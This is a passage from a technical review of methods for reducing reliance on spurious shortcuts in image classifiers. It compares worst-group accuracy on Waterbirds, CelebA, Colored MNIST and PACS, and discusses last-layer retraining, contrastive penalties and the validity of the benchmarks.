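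| Encoder | Source | Waterbirds, average (%) | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, average (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | Zaazou and Thomas | 74.5 | 51.3 | – | – |
| SigLIP 2, base | Zaazou and Thomas | 72.4 | 50.9 | – | – |
| CLIP, large | *SegDebias* | 84.4 | 45.3 | 87.6 | 72.8 |
| CLIP, large | *PRISM* | 89.3 | 36.4 | 87.6 | 72.8 |

The two papers on the larger encoder agree on CelebA but differ by nine points on the worst Waterbirds group. Weighting the groups differently could change the average but not the worst-group accuracy, so the papers must differ in some other way, perhaps in the wording of the text descriptions. A developer who uses such a model as a baseline should report the exact wording.

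The models never saw the Waterbirds training set, so they cannot have learned the shortcut from it. Zaazou and Thomas suggest that the cause is how the encoders represent scenes. They pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared each composite's embedding with the sum of the separate embeddings of object and background. For comparable vision transformers, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for encoders trained on class labels. The background therefore adds a strong separate component to the embedding.

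If the object and background components of an image embedding point in different directions, a later step can remove the background without retraining the encoder. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) splits embeddings into such components and keeps the one that describes the object. This improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA without group labels.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

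Park and colleagues' experiments on coloured digits come closest to an equal comparison. They started every method from a pretrained ResNet-50, let it use group labels, chose its settings by random search on worst-group accuracy, and ran it with three seeds. SCER adds an embedding penalty to the Group DRO loss, so comparing the two isolates the penalty's effect, except that the penalty adds two settings to tune. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The ceiling on accuracy is about 75%, as in the original Colored MNIST.

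| Colour agrees with label | Smallest training group | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,002 | 30.9 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| 90% | 1,469 | 7.8 | 70.8 | 72.7 | 73.0 |
| 95% | 731 | 10.1 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 72.8 |
| 99% | 138 | 8.5 | 45.4 | 38.7 | 56.0 |
| One group missing | 0 | 9.7 | 16.3 | 44.1 | 59.6 |

When the smallest group had at least 731 pictures, equal sampling and Group DRO recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The penalty added at most 2.1 points to Group DRO in those cases, but more than 15 points when the smallest group had 138 pictures or none. SCER's lead over equal sampling at 99% is less certain, because equal sampling's results varied by 10.0 points between runs. At 80%, IRM scored 25.0% and MMD 27.5%, both below ERM, so some invariance penalties don't help even with group labels and tuning.

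On PACS, Nguyen and colleagues compared versions of a network with six experts. Accuracy was 89.1% without alignment, 87.1% when the penalty aligned all environments, and 89.0% with their selective alignment. Adding two terms that govern how the router uses the experts raised the accuracy of selective alignment to 90.9%. Training took about six times as long as for an earlier mixture-of-experts model with the same encoder.

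None of these experiments includes a supervised contrastive loss. The nearest equivalent is the comparison of SpurCon with a reweighted logistic regression.

### Does the fault lie in the features or the last layer?

A contrastive term changes the encoder, so it should help most when the encoder has learned the shortcut in place of the features that define the class. Retraining the last layer cannot recover information that the embedding has lost. Zhang and colleagues saw such a loss when they strengthened the link between colour and digit, and the results of Park and colleagues also suggest one. At 80% agreement, retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 67.3%, while reweighting the groups and training the whole network gave 73.4%.

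Resampling cannot supply a group that is missing from the training data. Medina and colleagues tested this case using generated pictures of dogs in which the test pairs of breed and background never occurred in training. On the worst group, ERM scored 54.9%, Group DRO 54.4% and the best version of eX2L 66.3%. However, that version's results varied by 8.7 points between runs, and three of the five versions of eX2L scored below ERM.

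The opposing view is that ERM already learns the right features and only the last layer needs correcting. Retraining that layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to over 90% without changing the encoder. Jo and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Izmailov and colleagues as showing that ERM features can be robust when combined with selective reweighting. In the ProME experiments, refitting the last layer also removed the advantage of an invariance penalty.

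Pretraining can explain much of the disagreement in this evidence. When Joshi and colleagues trained on Waterbirds from random weights, equal sampling, Group DRO and last-layer retraining all had worst-group accuracies between 50% and 51%, about the same as guessing. The bird features that made last-layer retraining work must therefore have come largely from pretraining. A developer has more reason to try last-layer retraining first if their pictures resemble the pretraining data.

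An experiment could decide the question for a particular dataset:

1. Train one encoder with ERM, one with ERM and equal sampling, and one with the contrastive loss and the same sampling.
2. Freeze all three and fit a new linear layer to each, using the same group-balanced pictures, which none of the encoders has seen.
3. Compare worst-group accuracies, then repeat with two and four times as many balanced pictures.

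If all three encoders do equally well after refitting, the problem was in the last layer. If the contrastive encoder stays ahead however large the balanced set used for refitting, the loss has improved the features. If its lead shrinks as the balanced set grows, the ERM encoder also contains the signal, but a linear layer needs more examples to extract it.

*BiasFlow* (2026) points out that high worst-group accuracy alone does not prove that the encoder has become invariant. This matters if someone later fits a new classifier to the same encoder using biased data.

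Zaazou and Thomas tested that situation on Waterbirds with no conflicting pictures in the training or validation data. Their method, BAP, pastes each bird onto many random backgrounds, averages the embeddings to get a target, and trains the encoder to map the bird to that target on any background. An ordinary linear classifier fitted to the resulting embeddings exceeded 90% accuracy on the worst group. BAP also beat a control that trained on the same composites with cross-entropy and the same compute, which suggests that its loss helped. But the composites supply the missing groups by showing birds on mismatched backgrounds, and a developer can only make them if the objects can be cut out of their pictures.

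### Do the benchmarks measure reliance on shortcuts?

The best method on one benchmark can be among the worst on another. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that last-layer retraining ranked first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++. Across the methods in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, worst-group accuracies on these two datasets were negatively correlated. Even between Waterbirds and CelebA, the correlation was only mildly positive.

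They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. ERM must do worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and benchmarks that pose similar difficulties must rank methods similarly. To measure the difficulty that a shortcut causes, they define

K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ERM model) ]

where both probabilities refer to the worst test group. K is high when a model trained with group weights explains that group much better than ERM does. It was 2.39 on CelebA, 1.32 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on Colored MNIST and −0.47 on NICO++. A shortcut is therefore probably not what makes NICO++ hard, which may explain why it ranks methods so differently. ImageNetBG, a set of photographs for testing reliance on backgrounds, failed all three requirements. ERM's accuracy there had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points across groups,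 compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds.

K measures how much reweighting helps, so it would be low on a dataset where the shortcut had damaged the features too badly for reweighting to repair. Yet a contrastive loss could help most on such a dataset, because it changes the features. Bell and colleagues got almost the same values of K with Group DRO in place of reweighting, but Group DRO also works by changing the weights of groups.

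They recommend computing K for a new dataset and choosing the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. This was the best of three selection strategies, or tied for best, on five of the eight datasets tested. On those five, it scored at most 2.2 points higher than the method with the best average across all benchmarks, and on MetaShift it scored 3.6 points lower.

Label errors can also distort comparisons between high-scoring methods. Waterbirds derives its labels from bird species, so assigning one species to the wrong class would mislabel every picture of it. If 5% of the labels in the worst group were wrong, a classifier that recognised every bird would score 95% there, and a difference between 91% and 93% could come from fitting the errors. Giving some examples extra weight, as JTT does, also amplifies wrong labels. On synthetic digits, Joshi and colleagues found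 that group robust optimisation was sensitive to even a small share of wrong labels. Before comparing methods that score above 90%, it would help to have someone who knows the species check the pictures that all of them get wrong.
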